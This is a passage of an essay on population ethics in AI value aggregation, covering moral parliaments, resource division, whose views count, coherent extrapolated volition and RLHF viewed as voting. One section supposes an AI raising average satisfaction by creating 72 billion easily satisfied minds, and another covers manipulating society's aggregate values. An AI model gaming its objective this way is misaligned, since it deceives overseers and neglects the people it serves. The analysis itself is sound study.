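The lottery gives the majority a reason to compromise, because even a small group has some chance of getting its way. To avoid ending up with an option that almost nobody supports, Newberry and Ord would let the delegates bargain as if there were going to be a lottery, and then choose the option with the most votes. This only works if the delegates don't know that the lottery won't take place. That is easy to assume for imaginary delegates, but much harder to ensure if they represent real people who can find out how the system works.

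Newberry and Ord illustrate the method with Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40 per cent credence in a theory that counts only human welfare and favours the pie, 30 per cent in one that also counts vertebrates but not clams, 10 per cent in one that counts all animals, and 20 per cent in a ban on pork. If she followed the theory she finds most likely, she would choose the pie. If she chose the dish most likely to be permissible, she would have the linguine, which has a 50 per cent chance. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably settle on the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it.

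A parliament divided equally between Ann's view and Cara's would find it harder to agree on one of the four populations. Without a deal, the lottery is between D and A, with an expected score of 190 for Ann and 4.15 for Cara. Ann's delegates reject C, which scores only 150 on her view, and Cara's reject B. But if someone proposes 45 billion people at 4.3, both sides should accept, because the total of 193.5 and the average of 4.3 are both higher than the lottery's expected scores. An AI may be much better than human politicians at finding feasible options like this.

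The parliament can also produce a majority cycle. Newberry and Ord show that choices between two options at a time can form a cycle if three theories have equal numbers of delegates and rank three options as Ann, Cara and Eli do. They consider this a major theoretical defect. Negotiating every decision at once would remove it, but would be too complex to give any practical guidance. They also concede that fully specifying an acceptable parliament may be about as hard as finding the ideal form of government.

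Researchers have nevertheless applied these ideas to AI. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) uses Nash voting, in which ethical theories vote on the behaviour of a single learning agent. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) discusses an automated parliament that would simulate the delegates' debate and have an AI follow the outcome. In its example, utilitarian delegates want to replace humanity and Kantian delegates firmly oppose this. The paper warns that a parliament doesn't guarantee that AI will benefit people.

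### Dividing resources between views

People could each shape part of the future instead of agreeing on a single one. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (2025), Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant discuss dividing donations among charities in proportion to one's credence in the theories that recommend each. They note that philanthropists already use something like this to distribute billions of dollars. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, the philosopher Harry Lloyd considers someone who splits her earnings 60/40 between the charities that two theories favour. His approach then treats the theories as parties that can trade their shares.

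Part of the appeal, as Kaczmarek and colleagues observe, is that the two theories' favourite projects don't affect each other. This isn't always true in population ethics. Suppose half of the world's resources go to each of two groups. One group creates half of A, five billion people at 8, and the other creates half of D, 500 billion people at 0.3. The table compares this with tossing a coin for everything:

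| Outcome | Ann (total) | Ben (critical level 2) | Cara (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of A | 80 | 60 | 8 |
| All of D | 300 | −1,700 | 0.3 |
| Coin toss between A and D (expected score) | 190 | −820 | 4.15 |
| Half of A and half of D | 190 | −820 | 0.38 |

Ann and Ben are indifferent between splitting the resources and tossing a coin, because both add up the value of each life separately. Cara would much rather toss the coin. The five billion happy people in her half barely raise an average that includes 500 billion others, so the split gives her almost none of what she wants. Ben is pleased with the five billion, but he objects that the other group is using its half to do enormous harm.

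Division works best when people care mainly about their own share, or when some of them need only a little. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, describes a society in which most people want a good future of a familiar kind and a few are total utilitarians. The majority could have the Milky Way, and the utilitarians could have every other galaxy within reach. Each group would get almost everything it wanted, even if the utilitarians were a very small minority. This assumes that the majority don't mind what happens in the other galaxies, an assumption neither Ben nor Cara could accept.

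People can also trade for moral reasons. If most people care little about the welfare of digital minds, and improving it costs them little, a minority who care a lot can pay for improvements. Forethought is less optimistic about trade between views on which value keeps rising in proportion to resources. If the best use of resources is very specific on each of two such views, a joint project is unlikely to satisfy both much better than dividing the resources would.

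On both the total and critical-level views, value is proportional to resources, but people who hold these views can still both gain from trade. Without a deal, Ann would use her half of the resources to create half of D, and Ben would use his to create half of C, his favourite. The result scores 225 for Ann and −805 for Ben. If they instead agree to use 30 per cent of all resources for D and 70 per cent for B, Ann's score rises to 230 and Ben's to −510. Both prefer the deal, although Ben would still rather have an empty world.

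Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) describes a type of trade that may work well even in such cases. A moral public good is something that everyone values, whether or not they helped to fund it. In a stylised example, people can spend their resources on simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or on a good that everybody values. If they all agree to fund the shared good, each person's utility rises from 1 to 1,000. Very happy lives might be such a good, since they have value on both the total view and views with a moderate critical level. Cara would value them too if they raised the average.

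People who can trade can also make threats. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so she can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her resources. Whatever Bob does, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never been involved. Someone could also threaten to create miserable people. On views that give suffering extra weight, carrying out even a few such threats could cancel most of the value of the future. Threats also make it dangerous to base the disagreement point on what each side could do to the other, because people would then gain by finding ways to do more harm.

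A majority could ban such threats, but Forethought notes that it could also ban things that only a minority values. If most people found D repugnant, they might forbid anyone to create such a population, even in a distant galaxy. Whether this would be an abuse of power or a reasonable limit depends on the answer to the question that dividing resources was supposed to avoid.

The timing of an agreement also matters. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some deals benefit everyone only while the parties share uncertainty. For example, two groups who can't tell which view of population ethics will become dominant could promise to reserve some resources for whichever side loses. Once they know which view has won, the winners have no reason to agree. But an early agreement would bind people who later change their minds, and most people have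 barely begun to think about population ethics.

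## Whose views count when the decision changes who exists

Averaging, voting and bargaining all start with a list of people whose views count. Most decisions leave that list unchanged, but a decision about population can add people to it or keep them off it.

Suppose eight billion people are alive and an AI could create two billion more minds. Suppose also that 4.8 billion of the living (60 per cent) hold view X, which implies that creating the minds would be wrong, and the other 3.2 billion hold view Y, which implies that it would be right. If the AI asks people beforehand, X wins. But if all two billion newcomers would hold Y, then once they exist, 5.2 billion people out of ten billion think the AI was right to create them. Support for Y has risen from 40 to 52 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind.

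An AI that aims for whatever the resulting population would approve of can't choose between the options here, because a majority would approve of either one. If it creates nobody, 60 per cent of people approve, and if it creates the two billion, 52 per cent do. In other cases, a majority would disapprove of either option. Suppose the 4.8 billion want the AI to create the minds, but the newcomers would agree with the 3.2 billion that this was a mistake. Then 60 per cent of people would disapprove if the AI created nobody, and 52 per cent would disapprove if it created the two billion.

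### Why a vote can't settle the list

Designing an AI to follow society's combined ethical views requires three decisions, which Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, calls standing, measurement and aggregation. Standing is whose views the AI includes, measurement is how it finds out what those views are, and aggregation is how it combines them. Dan's contradictory answers were a problem of measurement, and the choice of a scale for Ann and Cara was a problem of aggregation.

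Designers have to make all three decisions in advance. They can't "let the AI figure it out", as Baum puts it, because the AI needs a list of people before it can ask anyone who should be on the list. Political philosophers call this the boundary problem. A people can't choose its members democratically until somebody has decided who may vote on the question. In the United States and elsewhere, for example, women first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. Arrhenius, who proved the impossibility theorems, wrote about the boundary problem in 2005.

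Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, mentions two principles that philosophers have proposed for deciding whose views count. The all-affected principle gives a say to everyone whom a decision affects, and the all-subjected principle gives one to everyone who is subject to it. Neither helps much when the decision is about who will exist. To apply the all-affected principle, we need to know whether a decision not to create someone affects that person. If we answer no, we have already accepted much of a person-affecting view, but if we answer yes, we give merely possible people a claim. The all-subjected principle runs into the same difficulty as the illustration, since the two billion are subject to the AI's decisions only if it creates them.

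Baum argues that designers can't avoid making ethical decisions by combining everyone's views, as some may want to, because choosing whose views to include is already an ethical decision. He adds that designers who give an AI a fixed ethical theory face a similar choice. If the AI is utilitarian, for example, they must still decide whether it counts the welfare of future people.

Counting someone's welfare is different from counting their views. Armstrong's question to the Future of Life Institute about who gets to count in a global utility function could be about either. If everyone alive held the total view, an AI that averaged only their views would still give great weight to the welfare of people born in a million years. Whether an AI gives weight to the welfare of people whose views it excludes therefore depends on the views it includes.

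### People alive now and people yet to be born

Armstrong has listed several groups whose utility functions an AI might combine: all of humanity, all current and future sentient beings, all beings that could suffer, and all physical entities. The last group includes rocks, which, as Baum points out, have no brains to scan and hardly any behaviour to observe.

People alive now are the easiest group to list, but there are disputes about which of them to include. About a quarter are under 15, so whether to include children affects about two billion people, as many as the new minds in the illustration. Baum also asks whether to exclude serial killers and other antisocial people and warns that ideas about who counts as mad have changed greatly over the centuries.

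With this list, later generations depend on the goodwill of the living. Baum expects that an AI using the list would neglect them, because people tend to care less about events that are further away. How much less is unclear, and he cites a review of 41 studies in which the measured discount rates run from −6 per cent, which makes later gains more valuable than earlier ones, to infinity, which makes later gains worthless. This worry is weaker for views about population than for everyday preferences, since anyone who holds the total view gives future lives full weight.

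Past violence also affects whose views are included in the average. In his 2024 paper, Baum notes that Indigenous peoples tend to place more value on future generations and on nonhumans than other populations do. Without the genocides against them, they would make up a much larger share of humanity, and the average might be quite different. An AI that ignores this history effectively gives extra weight to the victors' views.

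Listing everyone who will ever live would give future people a say, but people alive today would have almost no influence. In the extinction example, the 70 trillion future people would outnumber the living by almost 9,000 to one. It is also unclear which future people belong on the list when the AI's choice determines who they are. The table shows which view has the majority in the original illustration under each of three possible rules.

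| Whose views count | If the AI creates nobody | If it creates the two billion |
|---|---|---|
| People who exist whatever the AI does | X, 60% | X, 60% |
| People who exist as a result of its choice | X, 60% | Y, 52% |
| Everyone who could exist | Y, 52% | Y, 52% |

The middle rule is the circular one. The rule in the first row avoids the circle by counting only the views of people who will exist whatever the AI does, just as one person-affecting view counts only people who exist in every option. But small changes in when people conceive children change who is born, so almost nobody in the distant future would exist under every option. In practice, the first rule counts the views of roughly the people alive now.

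The rule in the last row makes the result depend on which minds the AI could create. If it could also create two billion minds that hold X, there would be twelve billion possible people, and 57 per cent of them would hold X. An AI that can design minds could give them any view, so somebody would have to decide which possible people to include.

Baum cites a poll in which most Americans opposed a range of technologies for enhancing humans, and imagines a superintelligent AI that follows humanity's wishes. Such an AI might never allow enhanced "posthumans" to exist. If posthumans had standing, so that their views counted too, the AI could balance their desire to come into existence against people's desire to stay human. But posthumans who never exist have no desires, so the AI would be balancing a preference people actually have against one that posthumans would have only if it let them exist.

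### Animals and digital minds

A list of all sentient beings would include cows and perhaps crayfish. Robots already manage livestock in some places, so Baum considers how including animals might affect farms. Robots that learned their values only from people could continue the present cruelty, or make it worse if they copied callous managers instead of kinder farmhands. Robots that also learned from the animals might find gentler methods, or might conclude that they should set the animals free. Farm animals exist because people breed them, so if an AI closed the farms, the list would eventually include far fewer of them.

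A cow's behaviour may show that it prefers grass to concrete, but not whether it prefers a population of ten billion excellent lives to one of a trillion drab lives, so an AI that wanted the cow's view on population ethics would have to make one up. It seems more sensible to ask people how much animals' welfare matters, although this leaves the decision with humans.

Digital minds, meaning machines with experiences, desires and the ability to reason, could have opinions about population ethics. If they are possible, it is hard to justify excluding them just because they run on computers. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) suggest two principles against such discrimination: if two beings have the same functionality and the same conscious experience, a difference in what they are made of does not give them different moral status, and neither does a difference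 in how they came into existence.

But computers can copy software quickly and exactly. Shulman and Bostrom point out that digital minds could multiply as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as humans would in several centuries. Under ordinary democratic principles, the resulting supermajority would control taxes, benefits and property law. The owner of a computer can also delete one mind and immediately run another in its place, so the balance of opinion could change overnight even if the number of minds stayed the same.

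Baum sees a dilemma in whether to give digital minds a vote. Excluding them because they would win every vote resembles apartheid South Africa, where a white minority denied the vote to a black majority, but including them could hand them control. Baum reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposes avoiding the dilemma by never building machines that deserve standing. He objects that such machines might be among the most capable and useful.

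Variance normalisation, which is meant to give everyone an equal say, solves only part of the problem. Shulman and Bostrom note that it mostly prevents a mind from dominating through unusually strong preferences. But it could also give a digital thermostat as much weight as a person, and it doesn't prevent a group from dominating because it has more members. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate minds that individually benefit more than humans from the same resources with minds that outweigh humans only because there are so many of them. Numbers are the bigger problem for an average of views, because a billion digital minds with ordinary preferences would have as much say as a billion people.

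Whether a copy deserves a separate vote depends on why we ask for people's views. If their views are evidence about which population ethics is correct, a million exact copies are no more informative than the original, since they all make the same mistakes. If people have a right to a say in what happens to them, each copy has its own future and so its own claim, which grows stronger as the copies' lives diverge.

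### Manufacturing a majority

The two billion newcomers could be the result of a deliberate plan. Baum defines manipulation broadly, as any action that changes society's combined values so that the resulting choice suits whoever took it. On this definition, teaching ethics can be manipulation, though he thinks such teaching is usually good. At the other extreme, someone could kill everyone who disagrees with them, and an AI that follows the views of everyone alive would then adopt the killer's views.

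Baum imagines two countries, one that invests in AI and one that invests in weapons. The first builds a powerful AI and instructs it to follow the values of all living humans. The second then kills everyone in the first, so the AI follows the attackers' values. Baum worries that a government might think such an attack worth the risk and miscalculate, with catastrophic results for both sides.

Governments have also tried to shape populations through births. Baum mentions Israel's fertility policy, which aims partly to maintain a Jewish majority, and the many countries that have sterilised people by force to limit particular groups. Creating digital minds could be far quicker and would require no violence. If many minds run the same software, a hacker could change all their values in a single attack, without creating any new minds.

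The AI itself could have a motive to create minds that are easy to satisfy. Suppose it scores each future by the average satisfaction of the people in it, on a scale from 0 to 1, and that eight billion people currently average 0.5. Shulman and Bostrom describe a mind with trivially easy preferences, such as that at least fourteen stars exist. By creating 72 billion such minds, the AI would raise the average to 0.95 without doing anything for the original eight billion.

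It is harder to say what is wrong with creating supporters than with killing opponents. Baum suggests three tests for whether a manipulation is bad: whether society's existing collective decisions oppose it, whether it worsens the choice of standing, measurement or aggregation, and whether an independent ethical theory condemns it. Killing opponents is bad by the first test wherever a society has democratically outlawed killing. It may not be bad by the second, because the dead no longer have standing and the AI counts everyone else correctly.

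Creating two billion minds may pass both tests. No existing law covers it, and the AI would measure and count every newcomer's view accurately. We would then have to judge it by the independent theory, which would need to include a population ethics. On the total view, creating the newcomers is an improvement if they are happy and harm nobody, whatever their creator's motives. It may be a harm on the average view, even if they never vote.

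Baum also considers a hybrid, in which an AI mainly maximises total experienced welfare and follows society's views when doing so would not significantly reduce the total. This would limit the damage from manipulation, but it would also commit the AI to the total view before it had asked anyone about population ethics.

### What the safeguards cost

A designer could have the AI combine the views of everyone alive on the day it started and never add or remove anyone. In the illustration, X would keep its majority however many minds anyone created later. Killing opponents after that day would not change the result either, because the AI would already have their views. But anyone who knew the date in advance would have a reason to kill or create people before it. A child born a day late would never get a say, and after a century or so, almost everyone whose views the AI followed would be dead.

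Armstrong's synthesis similarly takes one person's preferences as of a fixed date. He told the Future of Life Institute that his future preferences could be almost anything, since enough pressure might turn him into a Nazi. He would accept an average of present preferences and "reasonable" future ones, if we can define "reasonable" now. Applied to a whole population, this would let people alive today decide which of their successors' views count.

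The AI could instead draw up a new list before each decision. This stops the two billion from voting on their own creation, but supporters of Y could still win gradually. If they created 200 million like-minded people each year, and nothing else changed, they would be as numerous as supporters of X after eight years and have a majority after nine.

Weighting votes by lineage removes that incentive. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who copy themselves might have to share their voting power with the copies. If supporters of Y created the two billion by copying themselves, the originals and copies together would still have 3.2 billion votes. Shulman and Bostrom think such a rule may be fair to digital minds if we would accept it for humans who could copy themselves.

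However, a copy that has lived its own life for fifty years would still have only a fraction of a vote. The rule looks even worse if it applies to ordinary children. If parents left their votes to their children in equal shares and every couple had four children, each generation would have half as many votes per person as the one before, and the great-grandchildren would have an eighth of a vote each. The rule is also hard to apply to minds that aren't copies of anyone. A mind trained on the writings of millions of people has no obvious ancestor whose vote it could share.

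*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) argues that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change the principle of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of minds. Regulation could include quotas, or a bond that creators must post to cover the needs of the minds they create. Armstrong has also mentioned restrictions on copying as a rule that designers might add when they combine people's utility functions.

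A quota would need enforcement, and it would have to cover replacing minds as well as adding them. Bostrom and Shulman think society would need to monitor privately owned computers. They suggest that a digital inspector could search a machine, report any crime and then discard its memories of everything else. A contributor to *ideas wanted democracy in an em world*, an online discussion about emulated minds, argues that licensing would lead either to a huge majority of copies without rights or to an illegal underworld that the government brutally represses, but also thinks unrestricted copying would end in an apocalypse. Bostrom and Shulman accept some loss of rights, suggesting that illegal copies might face limits on their political power, which would penalise the copies for something their creators did.

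The larger difficulty is that a quota isn't neutral in population ethics. On the total view, refusing to create a billion happy minds loses as much value as preventing a billion happy human lives. A designer who sets the quota before combining people's views has already answered part of the question those views were meant to settle.

Proxies would represent future people before they exist. Baum compares a proxy to a trusted associate who votes for someone who can't attend. An absent voter can choose the associate and complain afterwards, but future people can do neither. The proxy would also have to guess what future people will think, which depends on who they are. In the illustration, a proxy who assumes that the two billion will exist votes for Y, and one who assumes that they won't has nobody to represent.

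The size of the proxy's vote also matters. If a proxy for 70 trillion future people has one vote for each of them, the votes of the eight billion living people hardly matter, and whoever appoints the proxy effectively decides the outcome. Giving the proxy a fixed share of the total weight would prevent this, but a proxy who favours Y needs only a little over a sixth to overturn X's majority among the living.

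Designers could influence how newcomers vote instead of limiting their votes. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a supermajority of digital minds that have good lives and want to protect humans. They ask whether it would be wrong to design someone's preferences so precisely, and note that many people would object to parents who genetically engineered their children's attitudes. In their later paper, Bostrom and Shulman say that designers should make digital minds likely to approve of having been created, but should avoid creating minds that are likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve. If designers follow this advice, the minds' approval will be poor evidence that creating them was right, because the designers will have arranged it.

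## What AI alignment proposals do about the question

Few designers would want to choose a population ethics for everyone else, and under several alignment proposals they wouldn't have to. An AI could predict what people would conclude after long reflection, learn how they reason, or wait for them to decide. Developers already train AI systems on people's judgements, which also leaves the answer to others.

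### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that a very powerful AI should start by working out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had matured together for longer. Its simplest example is Fred, who wants a diamond but asks for the wrong one of two boxes, so giving him that box wouldn't help him. A later post by Yudkowsky, *What I Think, If Not Why*, stresses that programmers should not put their personal values into the AI. Population ethics would therefore enter only as one of many subjects people would think about.

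Yudkowsky describes three ways this prediction can go badly, and all of them apply to views about population. Muddle is self-contradiction, as in Dan's circular preferences. Spread is unpredictability, which would be high if Dan would end up with the total view after reading one book first but the average view after reading another first. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

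The AI would then look for coherence, which means strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes, without strong opposition. Strength and clarity count as well as numbers, so a weak and muddled preference of 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference of 10 per cent. The AI would also need more agreement to steer humanity into a narrow range of futures than to keep it out of one. If people's extrapolated views were divided over D, the trillion people with lives barely worth living, the AI would probably not create them. That is a sensible precaution on most views, but on the total view it gives up the best of the four populations. Later in the document, Yudkowsky doubts whether these rules belong in the AI's starting design, because a rule that requires broad agreement is hard to replace without broad agreement.

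The proposal works only if people's extrapolated wishes agree to some extent. Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect this. Many disagreements rest on factual mistakes or poor reasoning, and others come from impulses that people would rather not have. Opposing groups' hatreds of each other tend to cancel out, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up.

Some disagreement about population would probably disappear in this way. Some participants studied by Caviola and colleagues, for example, had misread the scale or got the totals wrong. But Ann and Cara, who hold the total and average views, already agree on every fact about the four populations, and neither hates anyone. The impossibility theorems also apply to people who know everything and reason perfectly. They would know that they must give up at least one of Arrhenius's five conditions, but they couldn't work out which one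 from the theorem.

Yudkowsky accepts that humanity may not want anything coherent, and he thinks the AI must not force an answer in that case. The programmers could try a few other reasonable definitions of what people want, and if those failed too, the project should stop safely. This is a better safeguard than most methods of averaging have, because a weighted sum always produces an answer, however deeply people disagree.

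A partial failure is harder to deal with. Where people's wishes diverge, Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave options open, and he guesses that people would want it to give civilisation emergency first aid without deciding their future for them. But first aid can change the population too. For example, he suggests people might want to change the fact that everyone ages and grows weaker. Roughly 130 million babies are born each year, so if nobody died and births continued at that rate, the population would double from eight billion in about 60 years. An AI that ended ageing would have to allow this growth or intervene.

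### Who does the wanting

Yudkowsky would begin with the people alive today and let them decide whether to include others, such as chimpanzees, in the next round. He says he values the trillions or more who may live in the future, but thinks some of the key decisions rightly belong to the living.

Yudkowsky gives an example of what could go wrong. Suppose 80 per cent of people would still be selfish after extrapolation. They might adopt a rule that anyone with a computer may do whatever they like with it, including creating innocent minds and torturing them. The rule would harm none of the people voting on it, so only the unselfish minority would object. Yudkowsky calls this a real possibility. He considers having a "Last Judge" look at the predicted outcome before anyone starts the AI permanently, but the judge could only approve or reject it. He thinks that programmers who built in a ban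 would be taking over a decision that belongs to humanity.

The prediction may also create people. To find out what somebody would think after fifty more years of experience, an AI might have to simulate them in such detail that the simulation has experiences of its own. Repeating this for billions of people would create a vast population, and switching the simulations off would end it. The AI would do this before learning whether anyone approves of creating minds for this purpose. Yudkowsky suggests that the AI could use cruder predictions that aren't conscious, but he worries that this restriction might bias the results, including the answer to which simulations are conscious.

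### Whether reflection would bring agreement

In their 2025 Forethought essay *Convergence and Compromise*, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue that even under good conditions, most people probably wouldn't converge on the correct moral view and act on it. Their argument depends on whether a correct view exists.

If there is a correct moral view, Forethought expects it to strike most people as strange, perhaps even alien. People might then refuse to follow it or avoid learning about it. An argument that would persuade someone after millions of years of reflection might not persuade them today. Forethought compares this to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

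If no view is correct independently of what people think, one could still say that an outcome is better for a person to aim at if an idealised version of that person would prefer it. This idealised version is a kind of adviser who starts with the same values but has thought for much longer. To construct their adviser, each person has to decide how much it should trust first impressions compared with simple principles, which arguments should persuade it, and how far its views may move from their own. Forethought sees no reason why different people would make these choices in the same way. Even two people who became classical utilitarians might disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently.

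The essay illustrates the problem by depicting moral reflection as a partly random walk. People who start in the same place are still close together after a few steps, but may be far apart after many. To apply this to population ethics, suppose everyone starts with a critical level of 1 and so would choose C from the four original populations. Each of 100 steps of reflection then raises or lowers the level by 0.1, with equal chances and independently for each person. After reflecting, about 61 per cent of people choose C, 20 per cent B, 18 per cent D and fewer than 1 per cent A.

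Real reflection differs from a random walk because good arguments may pull people in the same direction, and people who talk to each other don't move independently. This is why Yudkowsky's definition has them maturing together. Forethought also expects AI advisers to remove many factual errors and obvious mistakes in reasoning. The random walk is still a useful warning that people may agree now only because most of them have given the subject little thought.

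Exact agreement matters less when there are few options. In the example, people with quite different critical levels all choose C. If an AI could create any population, almost every critical level would have a different best option, so people would have to agree much more closely.

### Learning how people deliberate

Another approach is for an AI to learn people's preferences about how to deliberate on moral questions and then deliberate in a way they endorse, instead of trying to learn their complicated values about subjects such as population ethics directly. A commenter on an online forum attributed this view to the computer scientist Stuart Russell after discussing it with him once, but added that they might have misunderstood him.

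One advantage is that the AI wouldn't need a consistent ranking from Dan, who doesn't have one. People may also agree more about how to settle a dispute than about the dispute itself. For example, nearly everyone would accept that someone who has misread the happiness scale should reread it and reconsider.

The agreement is unlikely to extend to the hard part. One person may think that anyone who finds D repellent should reject whatever argument led there. Another may think that people can't imagine a trillion lives and should trust the argument. Each of these views about how to deliberate largely determines the conclusion. So an AI that learned from both people would have to combine their methods, which raises the same problems as combining their rankings. People also stop deliberating for reasons that don't apply to an AI, such as tiredness or a deadline, so the AI may not learn when to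 stop from their examples.

The designer must also decide whose deliberation the AI learns from. In inverse reinforcement learning, the technique the commenter had in mind, an AI infers goals from examples of behaviour. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, points out that such methods still require moral judgement, because somebody must choose the examples. He asks whether the data should include the behaviour of clearly unethical people. He also argues that we can't work out what ought to happen just by studying what people do or believe, since they could be mistaken.

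Gabriel concludes that the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than to discover the true moral theory. This is attractive when people disagree about how to live together. But for population ethics it leaves open who is owed fairness, because a principle that everyone alive endorses may still seem unfair to the people who are created as a result of following it.

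### What it costs to wait

Wei Dai advised keeping options open while people work out what they value. Gabriel describes a related assumption among some AI researchers, which he calls the simple thesis, that they can solve the technical problem of alignment first and load in whatever values they like later. Some who accept it conclude that the philosophical questions can wait.

Gabriel doubts that the two tasks are so separate, because researchers' choice of techniques may limit the values they can use. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. This resembles utilitarianism, which tells people to produce as much good as possible. It is less clear how to train such a system to respect rights, or to aim for a world in which everyone has enough. A reward that depends only on the outcome is also a utility function, which can't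 represent theories that leave some populations unranked or whose rankings change with the available options. Researchers who build a reward maximiser first may exclude these theories before anyone has considered them.

How bad a delay is depends on one's view of population ethics. Suppose humanity could last a million years, with about the same number of people alive at any time, and the AI postpones all its large decisions for a century. On the total view, this loses at most one ten-thousandth of the future's value. The delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a good outcome by more than about one in ten thousand, which seems easy to achieve. But if only the welfare of people alive today counts, almost all the benefits would come too late, because nearly all of those people would be dead after a century. Someone with that view would want the AI to act quickly, even at considerable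 risk.

Helping people now and postponing only the decisions about population is hardly possible, as the example of ageing showed.

The share of people who hold each view can also change during the wait, even if no one changes their mind. Forethought suggests that people with altruistic views might choose to have more children, so that such views spread. Suppose 10 per cent of people hold the total view and have three children per couple, everyone else has two, and all children grow up to share their parents' view. After six generations, about 56 per cent of people would hold the total view. Children often disagree with their parents, so the real effect would be weaker. But if people postpone the decision to think about it, the outcome may depend on birth rates instead of their thinking.

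Past moral progress is only a limited reason to expect that a long wait will produce the right answer. Forethought points out that much of this progress happened because mistreated groups protested, went on strike and argued for themselves, which people who don't exist can't do. Whether the past century or two counts as progress also depends partly on population ethics. If American fertility had never fallen below four children per woman, the United States would now have over a billion people. On the total view, the fall in family size has arguably been an enormous loss, though hardly anyone considers it a moral failure.

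Dai's advice is still strong where a choice is irreversible and the delay is short, and these objections don't show that rushing would be better. But how long to delay and what the AI does in the meantime are themselves decisions about population.

### How developers train on people's judgements

Developers of language models already combine many people's judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developer then fits a reward model, a program that gives every response a score, and trains the language model to produce responses with high scores. The standard reward model assumes that the chance of someone preferring response y to response z depends on the difference between their scores:

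P(y preferred to z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z))))

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that this method treats disagreement as noise around a single correct judgement. When people really disagree, fitting the scores amounts to holding an election. With unlimited data and a separate score for each response to a prompt, the scores rank the responses exactly as a Borda count would, which awards points for each place in a ranking. This is equivalent to ranking responses by their win rate, meaning how often people prefer each one to another chosen at random. The rankings match because the best-fitting scores make each response's predicted win rate equal its actual win rate, and a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate.

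Suppose 100 people judge three answers to the question of whether A or D is better. The first answer favours A, the second favours D, and the third is that both have some merit. Of the 100, 45 rank the first answer highest and the second lowest, while 35 rank the second highest and the first lowest. The other 20 like the third answer best and are evenly split between the other two.

| Answer | Preferred to "A" | Preferred to "D" | Preferred to "both" | Average |
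|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A is better" | – | 55% | 45% | 50% |
| "D is better" | 45% | – | 35% | 40% |
| "Something to be said for both" | 55% | 65% | – | 60% |

The third answer wins, although only a fifth of the people liked it best. Halpern and colleagues mention the classic criticism that the Borda count favours bland options over ones that people either love or hate. For a chatbot, the bland answer may well be the right one, because it leaves the decision to the user. But an AI whose actions affect how many people exist can't choose an outcome that corresponds to "something to be said for both", so this training gives it little guidance on what to do.

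The result can also depend on how often the same answer appears. Suppose the judges are equally divided between the rankings of Ann, Cara and Eli, whose preferences over A, A+ and B formed a majority cycle. If the model generates one answer for each population, all three get the same score. Now suppose it generates two paraphrases of the answer for B, and the judges don't care which wording they see. The answer for A then wins about 56 per cent of its comparisons, each answer for B wins 50 per cent, and the answer for A+ wins 44 per cent. A comes first because two-thirds of the judges prefer it to B, and that comparison now counts twice. Halpern and colleagues consider this weakness especially natural in language models, which can express one answer in many ways.

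The last stage of training can turn a narrow majority into near-unanimity. In an idealised version, the trained model's probability of giving a response is proportional to:

original probability × e^(β × r)

Here β controls how strongly the training favours high scores. Suppose 55 per cent of people prefer the answer "A is better" to "D is better", and the original model gives each answer half the time. The fitted scores then differ by ln(55/45), or about 0.2. The trained model answers "A" 55 per cent of the time with β at 1, 88 per cent with β at 10, and 98 per cent with β at 20. In the last case, it gives the answer that 45 per cent of people prefer only 2 per cent of the time, even though the reward model recorded their preference accurately.

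### Making the voting rule explicit

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman, Russell and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should openly choose the rule for combining people's judgements. In one of its proposals, a jury ranks the responses to each prompt, an explicit voting rule combines the rankings, and the reward model is trained on the result. This makes the choice of rule visible, but the choice is still hard. In one of the paper's examples, 23 people rank three options, and three well-known voting methods each pick a different winner.

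In another proposal, a program learns to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate a response. The developer then generates a large sample of such characteristics, representing the people the AI affects, and combines the predicted ratings. Conitzer and colleagues also describe a more radical version, in which the AI holds such a simulated vote each time someone asks it something.

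A simulated vote could give weight to groups who rarely take part in AI training. But for population ethics, the predictions would be little better than guesses unless the program had learned from people's answers to such questions. Conitzer and colleagues expect it to work only for people, prompts and responses like those in its training data. A program that had learned from opinions about recipes and cover letters would still produce a rating for an answer about D, so the result could be mistaken for public opinion even though nobody had asked the public about it.

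Conitzer and colleagues start from a given population of people whom the AI will affect. They note that others may have to represent small children and animals, whose preferences are hard to learn, but they don't say how to decide whom to include when the AI's choices determine who will exist.

Another suggestion is to treat principles as the voters. People would justify their rankings of responses by how well each response satisfies principles from a fixed menu. The AI would learn to rate responses by each principle separately, and then learn how people combine the ratings. The menu could include total welfare, average welfare and avoiding the repugnant conclusion, but the theorems show that no ranking can satisfy all the popular conditions at once. Whoever writes the menu therefore has a large influence on the result.

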